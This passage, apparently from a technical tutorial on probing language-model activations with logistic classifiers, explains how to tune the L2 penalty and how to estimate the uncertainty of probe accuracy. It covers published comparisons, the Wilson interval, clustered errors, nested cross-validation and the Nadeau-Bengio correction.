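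The problem with C = 1 is that it implies a prior under which a probe with thousands of weights is almost certain about nearly every statement. If each weight has prior variance C, the score of an activation x has a prior standard deviation of √C × ‖x‖. The squared length of a standardised activation with 4,096 coordinates averages 4,096, so at C = 1 the standard deviation is about 64. A score of 7 already gives a probability of 99.9%, and most scores under this prior are further from zero than that.

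The table shows this for the running example. The last column gives the typical probability that the fitted probe assigns to a training statement's correct label, assuming the other training statements' contributions to that statement's score roughly cancel.

| C | λ with 384 statements | Prior standard deviation of scores | Confidence on training statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26 | 0.64 | 55% |
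| 0.001 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 6.4 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 20 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 64 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.00026 | 202 | 99.98% |

At C = 0.1 and above, the probe fits every training label almost perfectly, and raising C further mostly increases the norm of the weight vector. A researcher who compares only C = 0.1, 1 and 10 on such data may find nearly identical accuracies and conclude that the penalty does not matter, although C = 0.001 might give much higher accuracy.

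The same C also gives a weaker penalty as activations get wider. Repeating every standardised coordinate once doubles all the inner products between activations, which changes the scores exactly as doubling C would. A larger model's activations do not simply repeat those of a smaller one, but they have more coordinates, so the penalty from a default C that works for a small model may be too weak for a large one.

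### How much tuning gained in a large comparison

Gao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a probe loses by using this default. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and six two-class datasets, with five random splits of each. For the tuned probe, they tried 100 penalty strengths at every layer and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. The comparison probe always used λ = 1/n, which is C = 1. Both were standardised logistic probes, refitted on the training and validation sets together.

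Tuning raised test accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on average over all layers and by 3.08 points at the best layer (the one with the highest validation accuracy). The gain depended heavily on the dataset. The next table shows the published figures averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | Best layer, C = 1 | Best layer, tuned | Gain at best layer | Gain over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
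| Common (common-knowledge claims) | 67.1 | 73.4 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.2 | 76.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| CounterFact (factual claims) | 80.0 | 84.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| STSA (film-review sentiment) | 92.9 | 94.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 91.7 | 92.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Cities (factual claims) | 99.4 | 99.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, tuning raised accuracy on HateXplain from 69.8% to 77.0%, but on Cities it made no real difference (99.8% without tuning and 99.5% with it).

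Label errors may explain much of this pattern, although Gao and colleagues did not test this. The labels in Common and HateXplain are human judgements, and people often disagree on them. The sarcasm labels depend on which outlet published the headline, and the city labels come from a geographical database, so both should contain few errors.

The results for the mean-difference classifier in the same study fit this explanation. This classifier resembles a logistic probe with an extremely strong penalty, except that it used raw activations. On Common it beat the C = 1 probe for all six models, averaging 69.9%, but on Sarcasm it averaged 86.7%, five points below the C = 1 probe. The best penalty therefore seems to be much stronger for some datasets than for others.

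This explanation fits CounterFact less well, since its labels also come from a database. The row-wise split may be the cause, because a stronger penalty limits the harm from training rows that are related to a test row but have the opposite label. If so, part of the gain from tuning might disappear under a grouped split. This is a guess, since Gao and colleagues report no grouped results for the C = 1 probe.

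An untuned penalty can also change a study's conclusions. Averaged over the six datasets, a logistic probe on Qwen-3B with scikit-learn's default of C = 1 reached 81.7% at the best layer. GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions, reached 82.5%, and the tuned probe reached 85.0%. The three methods ranked in the same order on all six models. A researcher who used the default probe as the baseline would have concluded that GCS improves on logistic regression, even though a tuned logistic probe is more accurate than GCS.

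An untuned penalty can also make comparisons between models misleading. On HateXplain, probe accuracy at C = 1 fell with model size, from 71.3% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 69.1% on the 7-billion one and 68.3% on the 32-billion one. With tuning, it rose with size, from 74.1% to 75.2% and 75.9%. The C = 1 results alone would suggest that larger models represent hate speech less clearly. Activations in these models have 2,048, 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, and the penalty at a fixed C weakens as width grows, which may have contributed to the fall. This cannot fully explain it, because accuracy at C = 1 rose with model size on the other datasets where tuning helped.

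### A study in which C hardly mattered

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found far less sensitivity to C. They studied networks that take a partly labelled table and predict the missing labels. Their logistic probes used C = 1. In TabPFNv2, one of these networks, average probe accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9.

To check whether this depended on the penalty, they repeated the probing on 45 datasets with values of C from 0.01 to 100. Mean accuracy at each layer differed by at most 0.012 between C = 1 and either C = 0.1 or C = 10, and the same jump appeared at every value of C.

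Biloš and colleagues changed C for all datasets at once and compared the averages, while Gao and colleagues chose the best penalty for each dataset and layer. If a stronger penalty helps on some datasets and hurts on others, the average can stay almost constant even though tuning each dataset separately would help. Gao and colleagues also tried values of C as low as 0.0001, which is 100 times smaller than the smallest value Biloš and colleagues tried.

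The number of examples relative to weights may also matter. The tabular datasets have 150 to 2,000 rows and TabPFNv2's internal vectors have 192 coordinates, so many of these probes had more examples than weights, or nearly as many, which makes overfitting less likely. The description of the probes lists no standardisation step, so the same C may also have imposed a different penalty than it would on standardised activations. Fitting probes on both kinds of data over the same wide range of C, with and without standardisation, would test these conjectures.

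The results are compatible in practice. An error of one or two points would barely change a jump of 31 points between two layers, so Biloš and colleagues could reasonably use a fixed C. When methods or layers differ by only two or three points, a researcher can't assume that the default C is harmless.

### A procedure for tuning

The researcher starts with a grid of values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Gao and colleagues used 100 values equivalent to C between 0.0001 and 100, each about 15% larger than the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values between 0.00001 and 100,000, each about 13 times larger than the last. Three values per factor of ten should be enough for most purposes, because accuracy usually changes gradually with C. For the running example, 22 values from 0.00001 to 100 would cover the range from nearly equal weighting of the training statements to a nearly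 perfect fit.

To save time, Gao and colleagues fit the probe with the strongest penalty first, which keeps the weights close to zero, and then use each solution as the starting point for the next weaker penalty.

If the best value lies at either end of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid in that direction and try again. As the penalty gets stronger, the direction of w settles on the difference between the class means, and as it gets weaker, w settles on the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The researcher can therefore stop extending the grid once accuracy stays the same over a factor of 100 or so in penalty strength.

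Several penalty strengths will often tie on validation accuracy. Each of the 96 validation statements is worth 1.04 percentage points, so slightly different probes can easily get the same number right. Gao's algorithm goes from the strongest penalty to the weakest and changes its choice only when accuracy improves, so it keeps the strongest of the tied penalties. This is sensible because a stronger penalty gives smaller weights and less confident mistakes. Scikit-learn's GridSearchCV keeps the first of the tied values, so listing the values of C in increasing order has the same effect.

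Log loss produces fewer ties than accuracy because it changes with every score. It also penalises overconfidence, so selecting by log loss tends to give a stronger L2 penalty, which may be slightly worse for accuracy. AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold and is the natural criterion if the study reports AUROC. Researchers should choose the criterion before looking at the test results.

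Finally, the researcher refits the chosen probe on the combined training and validation sets, keeping C the same. If the code uses λ instead, the researcher rescales λ as described in the first section.

### Choosing a penalty with very few examples

A single validation set works poorly when there are only a few dozen labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on as few as two examples and varied their selection method with the sample size.

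| Labelled examples (excluding the test set) | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out cross-validation |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% training and 20% validation |

The running example has 480 statements outside the test set, so the last row applies and gives the familiar 384 and 96.

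The first row is almost no help in choosing the penalty. With two or three examples and thousands of coordinates, probes trained with nearly any penalty rank the training examples perfectly, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. In leave-two-out validation, each pair is only slightly more informative, because a probe that scores at random correctly ranks two held-out examples from different classes half the time. Averaging over all the pairs helps, but the results are not independent because the pairs share most of their training data.

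Kantamneni and colleagues ran into this problem when they used validation AUROC to choose between kinds of probe. At the smallest training sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score. The researchers broke ties in favour of probes built on sparse autoencoder features, so those probes were chosen most of the time. Someone who counted only how often each method was chosen would have mistaken the effect of the tie-breaking rule for better performance. Adding these probes to the candidates did not improve test results on average.

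With so few examples, a researcher can choose C using other datasets on the same model and layer, then keep it fixed for the new one. This loses some accuracy if the new dataset needs a different penalty, but it avoids choosing C almost at random.

### Nested cross-validation

In ordinary cross-validation, every example serves as validation data once. Choosing C by cross-validation on all 600 statements and reporting the highest accuracy gives a figure that is too high on average, just as the selected probe's validation accuracy is.

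Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon showed in 2006 how large the bias can be on small, high-dimensional datasets. They generated data with no difference between the classes, so the true error rate was 50%, and tuned support vector machines by leave-one-out cross-validation. The estimated error rate of the best-scoring setting was below 30% in 38% of the simulated datasets. Bias this large requires small samples and settings that can change the classifier a great deal, so tuning one penalty on 600 statements should produce much less.

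Nested cross-validation removes this bias by using two loops. The outer loop divides the 600 statements into five folds of 120 and sets each aside in turn for testing. The inner loop divides the other 480 into folds of its own, chooses C by cross-validation on them and refits the probe on all 480. The outer fold then tests a probe that it had no part in choosing. In scikit-learn this takes only a few lines:

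```python
probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(max_iter=5000))
grid = {"logisticregression__C": np.logspace(-5, 2, 22)}
search = GridSearchCV(probe, grid, cv=5)         # inner loop chooses C
scores = cross_val_score(search, X, y, cv=5)     # outer loop tests
```

If related statements must stay together, both loops need grouped splits. The simplest way to pass the group labels to both is to write the outer loop by hand.

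With 22 values of C, this code fits 555 probes per layer, or 17,760 for all 32 layers. A single validation split needs only 23 per layer, including the final refit, but nested cross-validation tests all 600 statements instead of 120. The five outer folds may choose different values of C, so the average accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than any one probe. If the five values differ by factors of 100 or more, either the penalty hardly matters for this dataset or the inner folds are too small to choose C reliably.

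### The dispute over restricting probes

Tuning λ on validation data assumes that the best probe is the one that performs best on new examples. Researchers have disputed this assumption since 2019, mostly for small neural-network probes, but their arguments also apply to penalties.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) designed the control tasks described in the first section because they worried that a flexible probe could learn a task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the activations. In the control version of part-of-speech tagging, every occurrence of a word has the same randomly chosen tag.

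A probe is more selective when the gap between its real and control accuracy is wider. In tests on ELMo, an early language model, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training) did little to make neural-network probes more selective. Restrictions such as smaller hidden layers and weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, worked better. The choice of measure also affected the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging than those on its second, but much less selective.

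Control tasks are of little use for choosing λ in the running example. If each statement has its own random label, memorising the training labels does not help with new statements, and control accuracy is about 50% for every λ. The researcher could instead give each subject a random label and put statements about it in both the training and test sets. Control accuracy would then measure how well the probe recognises subjects at each λ. However, with a grouped split of the real task, recognising subjects does not improve test accuracy, so there is less need to restrict the probe.

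Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe gives a lower bound:

information ≥ entropy of the labels − average log loss on new examples

A better probe has a lower log loss and therefore gives a tighter bound, while a restricted one may underestimate the information.

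On this view, the L2 penalty is useful only because it lowers the log loss on new examples, so we should choose λ by log loss rather than accuracy. For example, balanced true-or-false labels have an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a log loss of 0.47 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. If a weaker penalty leaves the classifications unchanged but makes every score +6 or −6, the log loss rises to 0.87 bits and this lower bound falls to 0.13 bits.

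The main objection is that most people probe a layer to learn how easily a simple classifier can extract a property, not how much information the layer holds. Even an untrained network may preserve nearly all the information in the text. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this problem.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort of extraction directly. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, trains a probe on them, uses its probabilities to encode the next block, and repeats this with more and more training data. For K classes, the total length in bits is

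t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

where the sum covers all later labels and each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. In their experiments, code length distinguished trained from randomly initialised networks and real tasks from control tasks, even where accuracies were similar. Online coding does not remove the need to choose a penalty. Since it trains probes on very different amounts of data, a researcher should choose C for each block using only the labels already sent.

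Later work partly reconciled the two positions. Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz (2020) compared control tasks with the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues, which serve as a baseline for the information estimate. They found that the two criteria for selecting a probe differ in error only by terms that do not affect the choice, and that the criteria mostly agreed in experiments. Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) defined a measure of the information that a given family of classifiers can use. Unlike mutual information, this measure can increase from one layer to the next, because a network's computation can make a property easier to extract.

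That definition suits linear probes well. A researcher who uses only linear classifiers has already decided what counts as easy to extract, and can choose the λ that gives the best performance on new examples. With a larger λ, the probe's accuracy would underestimate what a linear classifier can do with the layer.

Pimentel and another group of colleagues (2020) suggested plotting the best accuracy achievable at each level of probe complexity and comparing whole curves, which avoids choosing a single level. For linear probes, they measured complexity by the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which for a two-class probe is the length of w. A researcher who has tuned λ can draw an approximate version of this curve without training any more probes, by plotting validation accuracy against ‖w‖ for every value tried. If one layer's curve is higher everywhere, its advantage does not depend on λ,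 but if two layers' curves cross, their ranking does.

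## How much accuracy varies when few examples are held out

Suppose that, after the researcher has chosen λ, the probe in the running example classifies 96 of the 120 test statements correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy on another 120 statements of the same kind would probably differ, by an amount that depends mostly on the size of the test set.

### The binomial standard error

Let p be the proportion of all statements of this kind that the trained probe would classify correctly. Score each test statement 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. These scores have mean p and variance p(1−p). If the n test statements are independent draws, the variances add, so accuracy has variance p(1−p)/n and standard error

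√(p(1−p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the researcher uses the measured accuracy in its place. At 80% on 120 statements, the standard error is √(0.16/120), or 3.65 percentage points. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, which gives an interval of about ±7 points, from 73% to 87%.

Halving the interval takes four times as many test statements. For an interval of ±h, the researcher needs n = 1.96² × p(1−p)/h², which gives these test sizes:

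| Accuracy | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

An interval of ±2 points at 80% accuracy therefore requires about 1,540 test statements, more than twice the whole collection in the running example. Stratifying the split usually narrows the interval only slightly, as the section on splitting showed.

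The formula does not apply to AUROC, which is computed from pairs of test statements. Each statement occurs in 60 of the 3,600 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. At an AUROC of 0.95, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.004. An approximation that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 gives 0.021.

### Accuracies near 100%

If a probe gets all 20 test statements right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. But a probe with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

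The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this problem by computing the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the measured accuracy. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured accuracy. When every answer is right, the lower limit satisfies

1 − p = 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n)

and squaring both sides gives p = n/(n + 1.96²). For n = 20 this is 20/23.84, or about 84%, and for n = 120 it is 97%. In Python, the SciPy library computes the interval in one line:

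```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(20, 20).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")   # 0.84 to 1.00
```

The normal interval can also extend past 100%. With 119 of 120 correct, it runs from 97.5% to 100.8%, while the Wilson interval runs from 95.4% to 99.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals contain the true accuracy by simulating test results for true accuracies drawn evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 test items, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the test results, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on p did well at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two over the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary.

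The 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, and the problem is worse near 100%. A probe with a true accuracy of 98% gets 100 out of 100 right 13% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true value. For 96 out of 120, the Wilson interval is 72.0% to 86.2% and the normal one is 72.8% to 87.2%, so the choice hardly matters. The Wilson interval is the better default because it is just as easy to compute.

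### Related test items

All these intervals assume independent test items, but a grouped split keeps related statements together in the test set. A probe that does badly on one statement about a subject may also do badly on the others. If so, ten statements about that subject give a less precise estimate of accuracy than ten statements about different subjects.

The clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues describe, corrects for this by adding the covariances between results in the same group to the variance. If every group has m statements and the results within a group have an average correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

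(p(1−p)/n) × (1 + (m−1)ρ)

so the n statements are worth only n/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the 120 test statements cover 12 subjects with ten statements each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample size is 120/2.8, or about 43, and the standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 3.65 to 6.1 points.

With contrast pairs, the correlation ρ between whether the probe classifies one member correctly and whether it classifies the other correctly may be negative. If something about a subject raises the probe's scores for both members, the probe is more likely to classify the true statement correctly and the false one incorrectly. With 60 pairs and a ρ of −0.2, the 120 statements estimate accuracy as precisely as 150 independent ones would. Grouping therefore doesn't always widen the interval, and the researcher should estimate ρ from the test results.

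Estimating ρ requires a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with the clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every dataset size. With 12 subjects, an interval based on the clustered standard error is better than one that ignores the subjects, but it may still be too narrow.

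### Where the variation comes from

The binomial standard error describes one trained probe tested on new statements. Other things could also have come out differently:

- The training items: another 384 statements would have produced a different probe.
- The division: with a fixed collection of 600, chance decides which statements serve for training and which for testing.
- Optimiser randomness: some training methods start from random weights or process the examples in random order.
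- Numerical precision: the same model can compute slightly different activations on different hardware or settings.

Suppose the probe's true accuracy averages 80% and varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 120 independent test statements, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about √(3.65² + 2²), or 4.2 points, mostly from the choice of test statements. With 1,540 test statements, the standard deviation is √(1.02² + 2²), or 2.2 points, mostly from the choice of training statements. The ±2-point interval from the binomial formula would still be correct for that particular probe, but too narrow for a claim about what probes trained on 384 such statements usually achieve.

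Repeating part of the procedure reveals only the variation in whatever changes between repetitions.

| What the researcher repeats | What the spread of results captures |
|---|---|
| Training with new random seeds on one split | Optimiser randomness |
| Training on resampled training sets, with one test set | Training items, and optimiser randomness if the seed changes |
| Resampling the test results of one probe | Test items |
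| Splitting the same collection again at random | The division, and part of the variation from training and test items |
| Recomputing the activations with another batch size or number format | Numerical precision |
| Collecting new data and repeating everything | Training items, test items, the division and optimiser randomness |

Researchers often report repeated training runs on the same data split because this takes the least thought. For a logistic probe with an L2 penalty, these repetitions are nearly useless, because a solver that converges returns the same probe every time. The accuracy over ten runs would then have a standard deviation of zero, even with only 20 test statements.

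Theodoridis and colleagues trained their probes with AdamW ten times on a fixed split. In each run they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. For a given model, layer, task and distance, the standard deviation of test accuracy over the ten runs ranged from 0 to 9 percentage points and averaged 2. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

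But the test sets for their two-class tasks had only 100 images, 50 per class. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 100 independent images is 4 points, and averaging over runs cannot reduce it because every run uses the same images. The images were also not independent, because they came in sets that differed only in the concept under study, and for most tasks they all came from one simulated town, while the training images came from eight others. Testing on a new town is demanding, but results from one town cannot show how much accuracy varies between towns.

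This variation matters when interpreting a difference of three or four points between two layers. It does not undermine the main findings of Theodoridis and colleagues, who contrast concepts that probes detect almost perfectly with others near chance level.

### Numerical precision

A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of texts it processes at once) changes, and this changes the rounding. Rounding is also coarser in 16-bit number formats than in the 32-bit format. A probe may therefore receive slightly different activations in use than in training, even for the same text.

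In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how a probe's accuracy changes when it is tested on activations computed with a different batch size or number format from those it was trained on. The probe's weights and scaler stayed the same. The study used three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats: float32, float16 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but coarser rounding than float16. Khatri trained 768 probes, a third of them logistic, on film-review sentiment and spam detection.

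For activations at the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points across 1,392 such transfers, and in 74% of them it did not change. Of the individual classifications, 0.076% changed. On the film reviews, which had 1,066 test examples, 0.47 points is a net change of five answers. This largest numerical effect is less than half the binomial standard error for that test set, which is about 1.1 points at 85% accuracy.

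The effect was larger when the probe read tokens that the model had generated. Accuracy then moved by up to 2.35 points, mainly because rounding had changed the text. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of cases. A probe reading that token changed its classification for 12.9% of the examples whose texts had diverged, but for only 0.15% of those whose tokens matched at every position Khatri compared.

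Accuracy varies less between runs than individual classifications do, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. At the 20th token, 2.8% of classifications changed between runs, but accuracy changed by only 0.3 points on average. A researcher who relies on individual classifications should also count how many change.

Khatri trained each probe only once, so we cannot compare the effects of numerical precision with those of a new training seed. Khatri also found that in float16, the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceeded the largest number the format can represent, and 80% of the stored activations and outputs were unusable. Checking for infinite or undefined values before training catches this problem. Apart from such failures, researchers who probe the prompt can generally ignore numerical precision until their test sets reach many thousands of examples.

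### One split, repeated splits and cross-validation

A single split tests 120 of the 600 statements. The researcher can test more by averaging accuracy over repeated random splits or by using five-fold cross-validation.

To compare these schemes, suppose first that every training set leads to the same probe, with a true accuracy of 80%, so that only the test items matter. Two random test sets of 120 share 24 statements on average, or 20%, which gives their accuracies a correlation of 0.2. If V is the variance for one split, the average over J splits has variance

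V × (0.2 + 0.8/J)

The first term does not shrink as J grows, because all the splits draw on the same 600 statements.

| Scheme | Probes to train, without tuning | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 3.65 points |
| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 2.19 points |
| Fifty random 80/20 splits | 50 | 1.70 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1.63 points |

Five-fold cross-validation gives the least variable accuracy because it tests every statement exactly once. Five random 80/20 splits leave about a third of the statements untested (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and test others more than once. The 1.63-point figure is the binomial standard error for 600 statements. Real standard errors are usually somewhat larger because the training sets also vary.

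The schemes also estimate different things. A single split measures the accuracy of one trained probe, while cross-validation measures the procedure as a whole.

### Why fold scores are not independent

The five accuracies from five-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two training sets share 360 of their 480 statements, and each fold's test statements belong to the training sets of the other four folds. Dividing the standard deviation of the accuracies by √5 to get a standard error assumes five independent experiments, so it is not correct here.

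Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out the consequences. Let n be the number of examples and m the number in each fold. The variance of the cross-validated error is

σ²/n + ((m−1)/n) ω + ((n−m)/n) γ

where σ² is the variance of the error on one example, ω is the covariance between errors on two examples in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. Errors in the same fold are related because they come from the same probe. Those in different folds are related because of the overlaps between the training and test sets.

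Even small covariances matter because there are so many pairs of examples. In the running example, σ² is 0.16 at 80% accuracy. If ω and γ are both 0.0002, a correlation of 0.00125 between any two errors, the standard error rises from 1.63 to 2.16 points.

The researcher cannot work out these covariances from one round of cross-validation. If μ is the expected error, the product of two errors has an expected value of σ² + μ² for an example with itself, ω + μ² for two examples in the same fold and γ + μ² for two in different folds. To match the variance formula, an estimator has to weight the averages of these three kinds of product by 1/n, (m−1)/n and (n−m)/n. These weights add up to one, but the unknown μ² cancels only if they add up to zero. Bengio and Grandvalet show that estimators of other forms have the same problem, so no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every kind of data.

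Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because the 600 statements stay the same. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the bias is. In simulations with ordinary linear regression on 30 inputs, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ contributed substantially to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. When the data contained outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per parameter. Those regressions had no penalty, so the results may not apply to a well-tuned probe.

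### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

The theorem leaves room for useful approximations. The best known comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, and applies to repeated random splits. Suppose each of J splits gives an accuracy with variance V, and any two accuracies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

V × (ρ + (1−ρ)/J)

The sample variance s² of the J accuracies does not estimate V. It estimates V(1−ρ), because whatever the splits have in common does not make them differ. Dividing one by the other gives

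variance of the average = s² × (1/J + ρ/(1−ρ))

The naive calculation leaves out the second term, ρ/(1−ρ). Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of examples in the test set, which makes this term the ratio of test to training size. Software such as digimatchem's *corrected_resampled_ttest* uses the resulting formula, s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train), to compare two models.

For five random 80/20 splits, the bracketed term is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.2, so the corrected variance is 2.25 times the naive one and the corrected standard error is 1.5 times as large.

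Suppose five splits of the running example give 94, 98, 96, 101 and 91 correct answers out of 120. The average accuracy is 80.0% and the standard deviation is 3.17 points. The naive standard error is 3.17/√5, or 1.42 points, and the corrected one is 2.13 points. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore ±3.9 points using the naive standard error and ±5.9 points using the corrected one.

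The correction matters more as the number of splits grows, because the naive standard error keeps shrinking while the corrected one levels off at half the standard deviation. With 50 splits, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.7.

The choice of ρ is a reasonable guess. It matches the overlap between test sets exactly, but two random training sets of 480 also share about 80% of their statements. If accuracy depends heavily on the training set, the true correlation could be higher and the corrected interval could still be too narrow. Some researchers apply the same factor of 1.5 to five-fold cross-validation, where the test sets do not overlap. If the test items are the only source of variation, this makes the standard error 50% too large, but it is safer than using the naive figure.

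### A check by simulation

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how much cross-validated accuracy differs from true accuracy. The paper is about brain imaging, where researchers often train linear classifiers with about 100 examples and many more features, much as in probing. Varoquaux simulated two classes that a linear support vector machine could separate with 75% accuracy, then compared the cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on 10,000 new examples. He repeated this 1,000 times.

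The next table shows how far the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error were from zero, in percentage points, when he used 50 random splits with 20% of the examples held out for testing. The last column gives the corresponding estimates based on the naive standard error across splits.

| Examples | Actual range of error | Range from the naive standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
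| 300 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

The naive ranges were on average 0.26 times as wide as the actual ones. The Nadeau-Bengio correction predicts a ratio of √(0.02/0.27), or 0.27, for 50 such splits, which suggests that it works well in this setting. With leave-one-out cross-validation, the naive ranges were 0.73 times as wide as the actual ones, but the actual ranges were wider, at ±10.3 points for 100 examples.

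When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which did not depend on the training data, the errors were about as large, so most of the variation came from the test items. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to AUROC and also found that error bars computed from the folds were often too small.

When samples are small, the best of several analyses is also more likely to score well by chance. Varoquaux used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%, but with only four sessions the best variant reached 71%. A researcher who tried several layers, token positions and penalties on so little data, and reported the best result, could easily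 mistake chance for a signal.

### How much data probing needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the data requirements of probing* how many examples are needed to tell two probing set-ups apart. They trained logistic probes on samples of different sizes, each split 4:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They then estimated statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 80%.

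The test set size needed to detect a difference in accuracy between two probes depended mainly on how large the difference was. A probe on the language model BERT was typically about 13 points better than a probe on a deliberately damaged copy of BERT at telling whether two words in a sentence had been swapped, and a test set of 256 examples was enough to detect this. Probes on BERT and on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, usually differed by 3 to 5 points at recognising the tense of a sentence. A test set of 1,024 examples was too small to detect that difference, but 4,096 was enough.

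Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for planning how much training data to use. The researcher runs a small pilot study, takes half the difference in accuracy, and finds the training size at which a theoretical bound guarantees that each probe is within that margin of the best possible one. In their experiments, the formula always gave a large enough training size, but one far larger than necessary. For BERT and GloVe, it gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot, when about 16,000 were enough. Their method for estimating power, which simulates the planned comparison from pilot results, is more useful.

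### Dividing 600 examples

Holding out more statements for testing leaves fewer for training the probe. Suppose, for example, that the probe's accuracy would approach 86% with more data, and that with n training statements it is 120/√n percentage points below this limit. Suppose also that the researcher refits the probe on the training and validation sets together.

| Test statements | Statements for fitting | True accuracy | 95% interval |
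|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 540 | 80.8% | ±10.0 points |
| 120 | 480 | 80.5% | ±7.1 points |
| 200 | 400 | 80.0% | ±5.5 points |
| 300 | 300 | 79.1% | ±4.6 points |
| 480 | 120 | 75.0% | ±3.9 points |

Increasing the test set from 120 to 200 statements lowers accuracy by half a point and narrows the interval by 1.5 points on each side, which is worthwhile if the aim is to measure the layer. Increasing it from 300 to 480 lowers accuracy by four points and narrows the interval by only 0.7 points on each side. The usual 20% for testing is therefore rather small for a collection of this size, unless the probe needs a lot of data to learn the property.

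Real learning curves differ, but a researcher can estimate one without using the test set. If validation accuracy hardly changes when the probe trains on 192 statements instead of 384, the training set is larger than it needs to be.

Cross-validation largely avoids the trade-off. With five folds, each probe is trained on 480 statements, and all 600 are used for testing. If only the test items varied, the interval would be ±3.2 points. A researcher who needs a probe for later use can train one on all 600. Its accuracy will probably be slightly higher than the cross-validated figure, by about 0.6 points in this example.

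### Advice for 100, 600 and 5,000 examples

With 100 examples, a separate test set of 20 gives an interval of about ±18 points at 80% accuracy, so cross-validation is the only sensible choice. Even then, the estimate can be off by up to 8 or 10 points in either direction. That precision is enough to show that a layer encodes a property well, but not to rank layers with similar accuracies. It is best to fix the layer, token position and range of penalties in advance, and to choose C inside the training folds.

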